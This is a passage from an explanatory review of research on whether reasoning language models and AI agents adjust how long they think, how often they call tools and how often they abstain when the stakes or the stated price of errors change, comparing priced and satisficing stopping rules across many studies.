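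With a length penalty, the score might be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus c for each token, which is the priced rule's objective with stakes of 1. Developers can train for length in several ways. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) mentions rewards for efficiency. Some methods, including L1 and e1, change a model's weights so that users can control how long it reasons.

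A model that perfectly maximized the penalized score would think longer on problems where the benefit of extra tokens outweighed the penalty for them. It would have to learn to recognize these problems from their wording and from how its own reasoning was going. It would not have to learn anything about stakes, because every right answer was worth the same.

If the score depends only on correctness, thinking longer doesn't lower it, up to the limit on the length of the trace. Under the priced rule, the model should then continue as long as there is any chance of improvement, at any stakes above zero. Raising the stakes therefore gives it no additional reason to think longer.

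In practice, that reason can be too weak to have much effect. Suppose the limit in the exponential-error example is 100 steps. A model that stops after 60 is wrong about once in 800 attempts, and continuing to 100 would prevent almost all of these errors. One extra right answer in 800 is a weak training signal, so the model may keep stopping at 60 because of tendencies it already had. It would then have neither a price nor an aspiration level. With a price of 0.01 per step, stopping at 60 instead of the optimal 16.1 lowers the average score by 0.34, which is a clear training signal.

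Graves saw something similar when τ, the penalty on computation, was low. Networks trained in the same way took widely different numbers of steps, and many of them solved the problem. A small penalty leaves many stopping points almost equally good, so where a network stops depends partly on chance.

### Stopping at a set confidence

Developers can also control a model's reasoning from outside, without changing its weights. Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, do this with an explicit aspiration level. Every 1,000 tokens, a control program adds the words "Final Answer" to the trace and has the model complete them. The program defines certainty as the lowest probability the model assigned to any token of that answer. If certainty is at least 0.99, the program ends the reasoning and accepts the answer. Otherwise, the model continues until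 a later check passes, it stops by itself, or it reaches 32,000 tokens.

This rule doesn't use the stakes, the price of a token, or an estimate of what the next 1,000 tokens might add. Nogueira and colleagues tested it on 30 competition math problems, with 64 runs of each model. They scored a right answer as 1 and an abstention as 0, and deducted 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 point for a wrong answer. They kept the threshold at 0.99 for all four penalties, so a higher penalty changed the score but not when the model stopped.

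The best time to give up did change with the penalty. For a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, the highest-scoring cutoff was 31,000 tokens with no penalty for errors, 15,000 with a penalty of 0.25 points, and 11,000 with a penalty of 1 point. On questions it had not settled by 11,000 tokens, the model later gave more wrong answers than right ones, so it was better to abandon them when the penalty was large. Higher stakes can therefore justify less thinking if the model is allowed to decline to answer. In a stakes test that allowed abstention, this sensible response could look like a failure.

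A user could make Certainty-Guided Reasoning respond to stakes by raising its certainty threshold. In the exponential-error example, thresholds of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 would match the priced rule at stakes of 1, 10 and 100 if certainty equaled the chance of being right. The DeepSeek model's certainty clearly did not, since its scores imply about 14 right answers and 15 wrong ones per run by 31,000 tokens, even though the rule calls for abstaining when certainty is below 0.99. For another model, Phi 4, thresholds of 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 all gave the same average accuracy, probably because its certainty was usually close to either 0 or 1. Raising the threshold for such a model may not make it think longer.

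The model can also stop before the program stops it, so the combined system partly follows whatever rule the model learned in training. Nogueira and colleagues tried a stricter version that replaced the end of the reasoning with "Wait" until the model was certain or had used up its budget. This is closer to pure satisficing, but it lost most of the savings, rarely helped, and in some cases made a larger DeepSeek model less accurate.

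A description of a stopping rule can make it sound more like satisficing than it is. *Learning to Ponder* (2025) describes a controller that lets a model continue until it has "sufficient confidence" or runs out of budget. But the controller is a small trained network that outputs a probability of continuing. How much confidence is sufficient depends on its training objective, which could include a penalty for computation.

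### Stopping at a set price

In *Re-FORC*, Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2026) put an explicit price on computation in the control program. Its objective is the expected reward of the best answer minus the price times the computation used. They train a small forecaster to predict, from a partial reasoning trace, how likely the model is to answer correctly after various amounts of further reasoning. They leave the model's own weights unchanged.

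Suppose the best answer so far is worth 0.6 and a right answer is worth 1. The forecaster predicts a 70 percent chance of a right answer after four more blocks of 512 tokens, so the expected improvement is 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28. At a price of 0.05 per block, the total for four blocks is 0.20, which is less than 0.28, so the model continues. At a price of 0.10, the total is 0.40, and the model stops unless the expected improvement from some other number of blocks exceeds their total price. Because the forecasts cover up to 8,192 tokens, this rule, unlike the myopic coin-flipper, can account for cases where several more blocks together would help even if the next one alone would not.

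On four sets of math problems, Re-FORC cut a 4-billion-parameter model's computation by an average of 26 percent compared with fixed cutoffs, with no loss of accuracy. When the penalty on computation was high, the models spent a smaller share of their tokens on the hardest problems. Certainty-Guided Reasoning does the reverse, saving the fewest tokens on hard questions because the model takes longest to reach the certainty threshold on them. Re-FORC's forecasts are sometimes too optimistic, so the model continues when it should give up.

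The user sets Re-FORC's price for each use. Zabounidis and colleagues say that no single price is right. In their example, an agent determining whether a fruit is edible has to answer before the fruit spoils, but a botanist classifying the same fruit for an encyclopedia can wait. Re-FORC's rewards always lie between 0 and 1, so a user who wants to raise the stakes tenfold has to cut the price tenfold. If a tester changed only the penalty stated in the prompt, Re-FORC would keep using the old price, so even this explicitly priced system would fail the stakes test unless the underlying model itself responded to the change.

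Oh and Lee's system, StreamStop, lets a trained stopping policy respond to a change in the trade-off. A small network reads an AI agent's partial reasoning and decides at regular checkpoints whether the agent should stop and act. Stopping scores γᵗ if the agent would take the same action as after its full reasoning, and zero otherwise. Here t is the number of checkpoints the agent waited, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Oh and Lee vary γ during training and give it to the network as an input, so a user can change it later without retraining.

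In a simulated online shop, an agent using the model Qwen3.8-27B averaged 2,675 reasoning tokens per task with γ at 0.98 and succeeded on 40.3 percent of tasks. With γ at 0.99, it averaged 3,464 tokens and succeeded on 42.8 percent. With its full reasoning, it used 5,945 tokens and succeeded on 43.0 percent.

But a discount works like the house seller's 10 percent loss from waiting. At a γ of 0.98, another checkpoint is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a matching action by at least about 2 percent of its current value, no matter how much a matching action is worth. The user has to move γ closer to 1 to make the system think longer.

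None of these training objectives or control rules gives a system a reason to think longer when only the penalty stated in the prompt rises. The table shows where the designs differ.

| Design | Where the price or threshold is | When more thinking barely helps | What should lengthen thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive computation time | Price in the training loss | Stops early | Retraining with a lower price |
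| PonderNet | Prior in the training loss | Stops early | Retraining with a longer prior |
| Length-penalized training | Price in the training reward | Stops early | Retraining with a lower price |
| Training on correctness alone | No price, only a length limit | Little pressure either way | Possibly a higher limit |
| Certainty-Guided Reasoning | Confidence threshold in the control program | Continues to the limit unless the model stops | A higher threshold |
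| Re-FORC | Price in the control program | Stops early | A lower price |
| StreamStop | Discount factor given as an input | Stops early | A discount factor closer to 1 |

### Optimal in training, insensitive in use

Suppose developers train the dose checker only on pharmacology quizzes, where it learns to make a single pass because that earns the best average score. A hospital then uses it on a ward and states in the prompt that a mistake loses 1,000 points. The model still makes one pass. It looks like a satisficer to a tester, although one pass maximized its score in training.

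One model might always make the number of passes that is best at stakes of 1, while another reads the stakes and works out the best number each time. On those quizzes, where the stakes are always 1, the two models behave identically and earn the same score, so training on the score favors neither. Which one the developers get depends on other influences, such as what the model learned from human writing before reinforcement learning and which rule is easier for a network to learn.

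A null result therefore suggests only that the stated stakes don't affect how long the trained model thinks. It doesn't refute the claim that training optimized the model's use of computation. A positive result would also need an explanation, because the length penalty never rewarded the model for responding to stakes. The model might have learned from human writing that important questions deserve more care, or it might have encountered varying stakes elsewhere in training.

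A model is much more likely to respond to stakes if they vary in training and it can see them. Suppose half the problems in the exponential-error example have stakes of 1 and half have stakes of 100. A model that can read the stakes should learn to take 16.1 steps on the first half and 62.1 on the second. If the prompts leave the stakes out, the best it can do is take 55.3 steps every time. It would then think too long about the unimportant problems and slightly too little about the important ones, and show no stakes sensitivity. Reinforced Hesitation, which trains models under different penalties for wrong answers, tests a related prediction about whether they answer at all.

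To test the training process rather than the trained model, a researcher can train several copies of a model with the same price per token but different rewards for a right answer, then compare how long they think on identical prompts. If training follows a priced rule, the copies with larger rewards should think longer, even if every copy ignores any penalty stated in the prompt. Graves's comparison of networks trained at different values of τ was an experiment of this kind. When nobody can repeat a model's training, the best available evidence is how the model behaves on problems with low returns to thinking, as in the earlier table of six systems.

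### Changing the stakes in training

Economists have applied their tests of costly learning to the training of neural networks. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) used a well-known neural network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network uses the same amount of computation on every X-ray, so it cannot spend more on a difficult one, but how much it learned in training could vary.

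They trained the network on 112,120 X-rays, of which only 1.3 percent were labeled as showing pneumonia. The training loss weighted errors on X-rays with pneumonia by 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99 and gave the remaining weight to errors on the others. They trained the network about 400 times at each weight and averaged its predictions to reduce the effect of chance.

The network's scores responded to the weights almost exactly as they should have. A high weight on pneumonia rewards overstating the chance of the disease. At a weight of 0.99, the best score for an X-ray with a 1.3 percent chance of pneumonia is about 56 percent. Because this distortion is predictable, Caplin and colleagues could reverse it and compare what the networks had learned.

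The researchers first tested whether training produces the best network it can reach, which they call *capacity-constrained learning*. If it does, the network trained at a weight of 0.99 should have the lowest loss at that weight. Instead, the network trained at 0.7 did better at all three weights after they adjusted its scores. At 0.99, its average loss was 0.01365, compared with 0.01370 for the network trained at that weight. The difference is tiny, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

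The results did fit *costly learning*, in which training behaves as if learning more carried its own penalty. On this account, learning as much at 0.99 as at 0.7 would have increased the penalty by more than it reduced the weighted errors. A greater weight on pneumonia could lead to less learning because it also reduced the weight on the other 98.7 percent of X-rays, and the average weight per X-ray fell from about 0.31 to 0.02. Errors therefore mattered less overall at 0.99, so there was less to gain from learning.

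The support for costly learning is weaker than the evidence against its rival. When Caplin and colleagues resampled their data many times, only 53 percent of the samples met the theory's condition exactly. They point out that the test could have failed, since any swap of the results between weights would have violated the condition. They also describe their theory as an "as if" account, in which the inferred costs are *pseudo-costs* that need not correspond to electricity, time or any other real resource.

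Later work by economists uses the same idea. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats limited capacity, the difficulty of optimization and deliberate limits on a model's complexity as possible sources of the cost. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) derives how preferences written into the loss function change the benefit of learning more. Both papers are about how much a network learns during training, and neither implies that the trained network takes costs into account when it makes a prediction.

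The X-ray experiment also suggests that a model's training objective doesn't fully show which trade-offs the model will make. The loss included no penalty for learning, yet training behaved as if it did. Similarly, reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness might produce a model that stops as if it were penalized for each token.

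## Whether reasoning models think longer when more is at stake

Most training gives a reasoning model no incentive to think longer when only the penalty in the prompt rises, but a model may have learned to do so from human writing. No published experiment seems to have changed only the penalty and measured how much a current model thinks. Existing studies change the tone of the prompt, the difficulty of the problem or the price of a step, or they change the stakes but measure something else.

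### The nearest experiments

*Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing whether reasoning models think longer when more is at stake. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B wrote about 546 more characters of hidden reasoning when the prompt rewarded caution than when it rewarded confident, concise answers. The model attempted arithmetic and calendar problems 24 times with each prompt at each of two reasoning settings. At the high setting, it was right in 79 percent of runs with the cautious prompt and 67 percent with the other, a difference of only three runs. At the medium setting, accuracy was the same with both prompts.

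The wording of the prompts, rather than the reward, could explain the longer traces. In the same study, the model wrote about 300 to 360 characters more when a math prompt sounded like an exam. It wrote 1,100 to 1,300 more when asked to show its steps for review than when asked for the shortest possible answer. Neither change made the consequences of a mistake worse, yet the difference between the review and brevity prompts was twice as large as the difference between the two rewards.

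In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) varied the stakes. They gave five models a document containing a false claim about health, psychology or economics and asked for help with a task based on it. They had first checked that every model could identify the claim as false. In the low-stakes version, the user was, for example, updating a personal blog or private notes, while in the high-stakes version the user might be drafting an official leaflet that readers would trust and act on. The document was the same in both versions.

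Luo and colleagues expected a risk-sensitive model to refuse and to point out the false claim more often when the stakes were higher, the document looked more credible or the subject was riskier. None of the five models did so in every comparison, although GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B came closest. The tests measured what the models did and disclosed, so a model could pass or fail without changing how long it thought. Comparing the lengths of the traces wouldn't show whether higher stakes made a model think longer either, because writing a leaflet and updating a blog could take different amounts of reasoning regardless of the stakes.

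### Whether models can use the stakes

There is some evidence that models detect high stakes, which they must do to respond to them. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) reports a direction in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, that corresponds to high-stakes prompts. Adding this direction while the model answered a trivial question, such as whether to take a walk or do some stretching, made the answer more cautious and hesitant. Subtracting it on a high-stakes question made the answer more confident.

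This technique could improve a stakes test because it changes the model's internal state without changing the length or wording of the prompt. A tester could add the direction while a reasoning model works on a math problem and count the tokens it produces. However, the direction may represent an anxious tone rather than the size of a possible loss. The reported effects are on tone and content, and we would also expect these from the imitator that writes more when a prompt sounds alarming.

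Models can also learn to adjust their thinking to a number in the prompt. *e1* (2025) trained a model with an effort setting that the user writes into the prompt. Higher settings generally led to more tokens and higher accuracy, even when the prompt expressed the setting as a number of points. When the model was trained with a small length penalty instead, changing the setting affected neither tokens nor accuracy. So a model may learn to use such a number if the training reward makes it useful, but including the number in the prompt was not enough. Because an effort setting tells the model how much to think, these results don't show whether a model would work that out from the consequences of an error, which is what a stakes test measures.

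### Threats, tips and appeals

Many users believe that models work harder for money or under threat. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has claimed that models tend to do better if people threaten them. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested both ideas on difficult benchmarks and found no meaningful effect on performance. Some prompts greatly changed the results on individual questions, but nobody could reliably predict which. The study compared nine prompt variations with a baseline on five models, with nearly 5,000 trials per prompt for each model, according to Aktagon's *Do Threats and Tips Actually Improve AI Performance?* (2026). Only one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was a reasoning model.

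The result is about accuracy, which can stay the same while effort rises, as it did on most tasks for the students in Nairobi. A model might likewise spend more tokens on a question it still can't answer. The experiment does make it unlikely that threats or tips dependably improve answers, at least from models like these.

*Artificial Effort* reached a similar result with a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer. Models did slightly better with the bonus than without it, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and giving the model a human persona did not produce a clear response either. The paper concludes that language models always exert the maximum effort their architecture allows. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the experiment measured correct answers rather than effort. If effort were always at its maximum, it would also be hard to explain why exam-like wording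 or irrelevant text changes the length of a model's reasoning so much.

Token counts are available for one older model, Mistral 7B, in *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026). Mistral 7B is not a reasoning model, so the counts describe its ordinary output. It averaged 452 tokens with a neutral prompt, 440 when the prompt offered money, and 470 when it threatened a loss of money. Both differences from the neutral prompt are probably real, but they go in opposite directions, whereas a priced reasoner should put in more effort in both cases. A prompt about legacy, with no money involved, shortened the output to 423 tokens, a larger change than either. The average performance score was also slightly lower with the offer and the threat than with the neutral prompt, although the drop under the threat could be chance.

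A direct appeal for effort has a clearer effect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a writing competition whose prize was funding for a healthcare program at a children's hospital. The researchers offered the same prize in every case, but in half of them they added a passage stressing the importance of the competition and the need to perform well. Seven models each did four kinds of task. In 25 of the 28 combinations, judges preferred the work written with the appeal clearly more often than chance would explain. That work won 77 percent of comparisons overall, ranging from 62 percent for translations to 84 percent for essays.

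The hospital stood to gain the same amount with or without the appeal, so the improvement was a response to the instruction. A test that compared a dull quiz with an emotional plea could produce a similar improvement, which could be mistaken for an effect of the stakes. The study also measured the quality of the finished text, which could improve without extra reasoning. Still, the result shows that these models could do better when the prompt demanded it, so if they didn't respond to a prize, that would not mean they were already doing their best.

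### Longer traces on harder problems

There is much better evidence that models think longer about difficult problems. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, compared 1,854 people with six reasoning models on a task with no single correct answer. Each person saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that more clearly violated a hate speech policy. The models judged the same pairs. Davidson made some choices easy by putting a severe slur in one post and mild language in the other, and made others difficult by putting the same slur, or none, in both, so the choice depended on secondary features such as the topic and the replies.

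People took 31 percent longer when the offensive language in the two posts was the same. Models also used more reasoning tokens on these pairs, from 51 percent more for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 306 percent more for Qwen 3.5 9B. On individual decisions, the length of a model's trace correlated only weakly with the time a person took (0.15 to 0.19). When Davidson averaged over all the pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlations rose to between 0.85 and 0.93.

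Davidson explains the pattern with a form of satisficing. Someone can settle an easy pair of posts by comparing them on the most important feature, and needs to consider other features only if that one doesn't separate them. But a reasoner using priced computation would also stop early on an easy pair, because further checking is unlikely to change the choice.

The stakes probably fell as the difficulty rose, because if two posts are about equally offensive, choosing the wrong one does little harm. A priced reasoner that took this into account would choose quickly, yet the models thought longer about such pairs. This is only weak evidence against pricing, because a model has to compare the posts before it can detect that they are nearly equal, and the prompt didn't include a scoring rule that made close calls unimportant.

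Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, draw a stronger conclusion from a logic puzzle they call the Variable Attribution Task. A model sees a list of on/off variables and the outcomes of several trials, and must find the two variables that determine the outcome through a rule such as "both must be on." There are 3 possible pairs with three variables and 120 with sixteen. Hu and colleagues generated 3,000 puzzles with 3 to 16 variables and ten rules, and gave them to two reasoning models and two related models without a separate reasoning phase.

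The models' reasoning grew steadily longer with the number of variables and trials. They usually solved small puzzles by testing one pair at a time against all the trials, but on larger ones they more often went through the trials and crossed out every pair that each trial ruled out. Crossing out works well for a rule like "both must be on", where one positive trial can eliminate many pairs. It works less well for *exclusive or*, where the outcome is positive when exactly one of the two variables is on, and the Qwen reasoning model hardly ever used it on those puzzles.

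Hu and colleagues call this compelling evidence that *resource rationality*, which means weighing expected benefit against the computation required, can emerge without a reward for saving computation. Their best evidence is the choice of method, because it varied with how much work each method was likely to save. But a satisficer also benefits from a faster method, since it reaches its standard sooner. A model could also have learned both methods from human solutions, along with a habit of using crossing out on long lists.

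The growth in length is even weaker evidence. A simple program that checks every pair would take longer on a larger puzzle without weighing anything. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 stayed nearly perfectly accurate throughout, so it never visibly gave up accuracy to save tokens. A priced reasoner makes that trade when returns fall, but a satisficer with a fixed standard does not. Constant accuracy therefore fits the fixed standard at least as well, unless the penalty on thinking was so small that the priced reasoner's extra errors were too rare to notice.

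Neither experiment changed the stakes or the price while keeping the problem the same. Hu and colleagues' puzzles would suit such a test because a program can check the answers and the designer controls how much work each puzzle requires.

### Long failures

Failed attempts can also help distinguish the two stopping rules. A system that stops when more computation isn't worth the time should abandon an attempt that is not making progress, while one that stops only when its answer meets a standard should persist. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, looked for this difference in published data on people and six open reasoning models. Hard problems both take longer and cause more failures, so Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

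The main data came from H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a grid of colored squares. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 percent longer than their failures. The models' successful traces were about 21 percent shorter than their failed ones. When Wang analyzed both groups together, the ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people (a difference of −0.66 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.50).

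People's recorded actions suggest that some gave up early. Among failed attempts, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. The models' failed traces contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length. The four models that provided most of the data had error rates between about 80 and 95 percent, so the models' behavior on H-ARC mostly shows what they do when they cannot find the answer.

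Results on two other tasks were less uniform. On INTUIT, which asks for physical and social inferences from short stories, the pattern was similar to H-ARC's, with a difference of −0.41. On Cortes, a test of reasoning about relations, the result depended on the analysis. When Wang analyzed the models alone, their successful traces were about 36 percent longer than their failed ones, as with people. When he analyzed both groups together on the 58 problems they shared, the models' successful traces were about 39 percent shorter. The joint analysis estimates each problem's difficulty mostly from the much larger human sample. Since each model made only five to eight errors on Cortes, neither result is strong evidence of how these models handle failure there.

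A more general weakness is that the data contain only one attempt per model on each problem. The pooled comparison is therefore between models that solved a problem and other models that did not, and it can't show how one model's failures differ from its own successes. *ShorterBetter* (2025) makes that comparison for two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It gave each model ten attempts at each of 150 math problems and kept the problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Wrong attempts were on average 5,541 tokens longer than correct ones for one model and 5,910 tokens longer for the other.

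We would expect long failures from a satisficer that has not met its standard. Suppose one attempt at a problem starts with a good approach, with returns to thinking of 0.1, and another starts with a poor one, with returns of 0.01. A satisficer that thinks until its chance of error falls to 10 percent takes 16.1 steps on the good approach and would need 161 on the poor one. If the output limit is 100 steps, it has to stop the poor attempt there, with an 18 percent chance of error. Its failed attempts are then longer on average than its successful ones.

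This explanation needs the limit, or something like it. A satisficer that always reached its standard and judged its own confidence accurately would be wrong just as often after a short attempt as after a long one. In the coin example, a person who waits for a lead of three is right 89 percent of the time whether she needed three flips or twenty-one. The greater length of failed attempts suggests that the model reached the limit, lowered its standard after a long search, or became confident for bad reasons.

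A priced rule produces the same pattern if the price of thinking is close to zero. At a price of 0.01 per step, a priced reasoner that recognized the poor approach would abandon it at once. At a price of 0.0001, it takes 62.1 steps on the good approach and 391 on the poor one, and it is still ten times as likely to be wrong on the poor one when it stops. Hu and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1's training as rewarding only correct answers, which puts no price on thinking. People could follow the same rule and still give up sooner, because time they spend on a puzzle is time they can't spend on anything else.

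Wang similarly suggests that models may continue because they treat another step as likely to help, or because training has rewarded features of long answers for their own sake. To measure how much the extra steps help, he proposes randomly assigning different token limits to repeated attempts at the same problem. If accuracy keeps rising with the limit, long failures may result from a policy that helps on average. If accuracy levels off, the model is wasting tokens beyond that point. There is some reason to expect waste on the hardest questions, since He and colleagues found that length made little difference on questions a model rarely solved. To show which stopping rule the model follows, the experiment would also have to vary the stakes or the price of computation.

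Models don't always persist, however. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites work by Shojaee and colleagues in which reasoning effort fell sharply once problems became hard. A priced rule, a falling standard of quality, or a learned habit of giving short answers to problems that look unfamiliar can explain this more easily than a fixed standard can.

### Putting a price on each step

Changing the price is a more direct way to separate these explanations. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) did this with tool-using agents, giving them questions that required facts from two different pages of a small encyclopedia. An agent had eight actions in all and could use each one to search for a page, look up a keyword or give its answer. On some questions, the search tool returned an irrelevant paragraph every time. On others, it worked throughout, recovered after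 one to three failures, or broke down partway. A good agent therefore had to give a failing tool some chance to recover but eventually stop using it if it didn't.

To test whether the agents recognized the failures, Zhang and colleagues asked them whether each result was useful. They asked in a separate copy of the conversation, so the agent did not see the question when it continued its search. The agents called the broken tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time, but most kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 called five results in a row useless on 284 questions. When allowed to continue, it ran out of actions on 282 of them. When the program controlling the agent instead allowed it only to answer after those five results, it got 114 of the 284 right from memory.

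The basic prompt did not mention the limit of eight actions, or that an unanswered question would count as wrong. The *budget* prompt stated both, showed a running count of actions left, and allowed the agent to answer from memory. The *call cost* prompt added that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong or missing answer earned nothing, and each search or lookup deducted 0.05 points. Comparing these two conditions tests price sensitivity. The table shows the results for four open models that ran without a reasoning mode, averaged over the six patterns of tool failure. The numbers of calls are calculated from the scores that Zhang and colleagues report.

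| Model | Calls, no price | Calls, with price | Correct, no price | Correct, with price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 5.0 | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4 | 5.3 | 31.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.9 | 46.4% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 | 3.5 | 58.1% | 57.5% |

The price changed the average number of calls by little more than a tenth of a call. When calls have no price, a priced reasoner has good reason to use all eight actions, because the tool may recover. At 0.05 points per call, it should continue only if another call raises its chance of a correct answer by at least 5 percentage points, or if the gain from several calls together covers their total price. After five useless results, the three smaller models were right 15 to 17 percent of the time if they answered at once and at most 7 percent of the time if they continued. They should have stopped then, but even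 with the price stated, they gave most of their answers on the broken-tool questions at the last possible action.

Zhang and colleagues also checked what the agents' stopping depended on. They compared how often agents answered at the same step when they had judged every result so far useless and when they had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. An agent that stops because useless results have piled up should answer more often in the first case. With the price stated, the three smaller models answered less often in that case, by 17 to 19 percentage points. Qwen3-32B answered more often, by 9 points, but the difference shrank to 4 points, which could be chance, when questions with the same pattern of failure were compared.

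This behavior looks more like satisficing than pricing. An agent that searches until it finds something satisfactory will keep searching as long as every result is useless, and will guess only when it has no actions left. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit to sixteen actions, the three smaller models typically waited until the sixteenth to answer the broken-tool questions, and succeeded no more often. A system that took a fixed budget from the prompt would do the same on those questions, but it would have no reason to answer sooner when the tool works. Telling the agent in the prompt to answer after five useless results in a row helped only partly. The agents consistently stopped when their own judgments implied they should only if the control program enforced that rule.

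Larger models and reasoning modes did not behave much more as priced computation predicts. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97 percent of the broken-tool questions, compared with 11 percent with it off. It also answered before seeing a single real result on 47 percent of the questions where the tool would have recovered after two failures, which suggests it was not simply judging a broken tool to be useless. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help, but it still used up all its actions on 45 percent of the questions where the enforced rule would have made it answer.

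Claude Haiku did change its behavior when the prompt included the price. It answered almost every question, and its average score after subtracting the price of its calls was 0.15 points higher than with the basic prompt. But the prompt with the price also included the limit, the penalty for leaving a question unanswered and the option of answering from memory. Zhang and colleagues did not test Claude Haiku with this other information but without the price, so either the price or any of the other information could have caused the change.

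These results concern calls to a tool, and a model might treat its own reasoning tokens differently. The stakes also never varied, since a correct answer was always worth 1 point. Testing whether Claude Haiku responds to stakes would take two more conditions. One would keep the limit but remove the deduction for each call, and the other would award 10 points for a correct answer while still deducting 0.05 per call. An agent that uses priced computation should make fewer calls with the deduction than without it, and more calls when a correct answer earns 10 points than when it earns 1.

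## Whether models answer less readily when errors cost more

A model that can decline to answer can also respond to higher stakes by declining more often. If the dose checker could refer doubtful orders to a pharmacist, it might refer them on the ward and guess on the quiz, while running the same number of passes in both. Researchers have tested this choice more directly than they have tested thinking time. In two large experiments, they varied the penalty stated in the prompt but kept the questions the same.

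### The confidence that a penalty requires

Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and −λ points for a wrong answer, where λ is the *error penalty*. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect p − λ(1 − p) points from giving it. This is better than abstaining when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

A model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50 percent sure at a penalty of 1, 91 percent sure at a penalty of 10, and 99 percent sure at a penalty of 100. The stakes, S, are 1 + λ, the difference in score between a right answer and a wrong one.

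Once a model has an answer, following this rule takes almost no extra thinking, because the model only has to compare its confidence with the threshold. The insurance question proposed for the stakes test requires a similar comparison, so these experiments give some idea of how models would handle it. A model that answers whenever it reaches a fixed level of confidence would abstain equally often at every penalty.

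### Penalties stated in the prompt

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, at error penalties from 0.1 to 100. The questions came from a set of grade-school math problems, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a test so hard that most of the models' answers were wrong. The prompt stated the scoring rule, in which only the size of the penalty changed, and asked for either an answer with a confidence level or the word "ABSTAIN".

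The models rarely abstained, and hardly more often as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which is reasonable because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But at the same confidence, they should have abstained more often when the penalty was higher. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 nano's confidence averaged 51 percent, far below the 91 percent or more that the rule requires for answering. Its decisions agreed with the rule only 19 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking averaged 76 percent confidence and agreed with the rule 12 percent of the time.

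Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, counting an answer only if the model's stated confidence was high enough for the penalty. They divided each score by 1 + λ to make scores comparable across penalties. On Humanity's Last Exam at the higher penalties, applying the rule raised GPT-5 nano's score from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169. The gains for the ten models ranged from 0.31 to 0.69.

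All ten still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining, because they were overconfident. Qwen3-Next-Thinking, for example, stated an average confidence of 94 percent, so the rule let through many of its wrong answers. The improvement from the outside rule shows how much the models lost by not acting on their stated confidence, but better decisions alone would not have made them safe to use at these penalties. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may also differ from whatever internal estimate a model uses.

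Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, ran a larger test on eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They compared penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 with a prompt that stated no penalty. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained in any of about 70,000 responses. Error rates ranged from 6 to 36 percent. A model that is wrong 6 percent of the time, and cannot tell which of its answers are doubtful, should answer everything up to a penalty of about 16. At a penalty of 100, answering everything loses that model about 5 points per question, and loses a model that is wrong 36 percent of the time about 35.

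On graduate-level science questions, some models did abstain more when the penalty for a wrong answer was higher. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9 percent with no penalty to 20.8 percent at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6 to 10.9 percent. Mohamadi and colleagues call frontier models "penalty-blind", which is too strong for these two. But both still abstained far too rarely. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is 99 percent confident, and none of the eleven models got more than about three-quarters of these questions right.

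A model can also mention the penalty in its reasoning without acting on it. On a problem about salaries, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the question was ambiguous, that a mistake would lose 5 points, and that "I don't know" was the safest response, but it then gave a wrong answer. On a problem about kittens with a penalty of 25, DeepSeek-R1 noted the risk, reread the question and abstained.

### Why models may not follow the rule

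To follow the rule, a model has to estimate its confidence, convert the penalty into a threshold, and compare the two. If any step fails, its abstention rate could stay the same as the penalty changes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests that at least one model can make the comparison. With no instructions about a threshold, Google's Gemma 27B tended to abstain when its confidence was below about 39 percent. By the formula above, that threshold is correct if a wrong answer loses 0.63 points. When the prompt gave Gemma a threshold, it abstained more often as the threshold rose, although it weighted its own confidence only about two-thirds as much as it should have.

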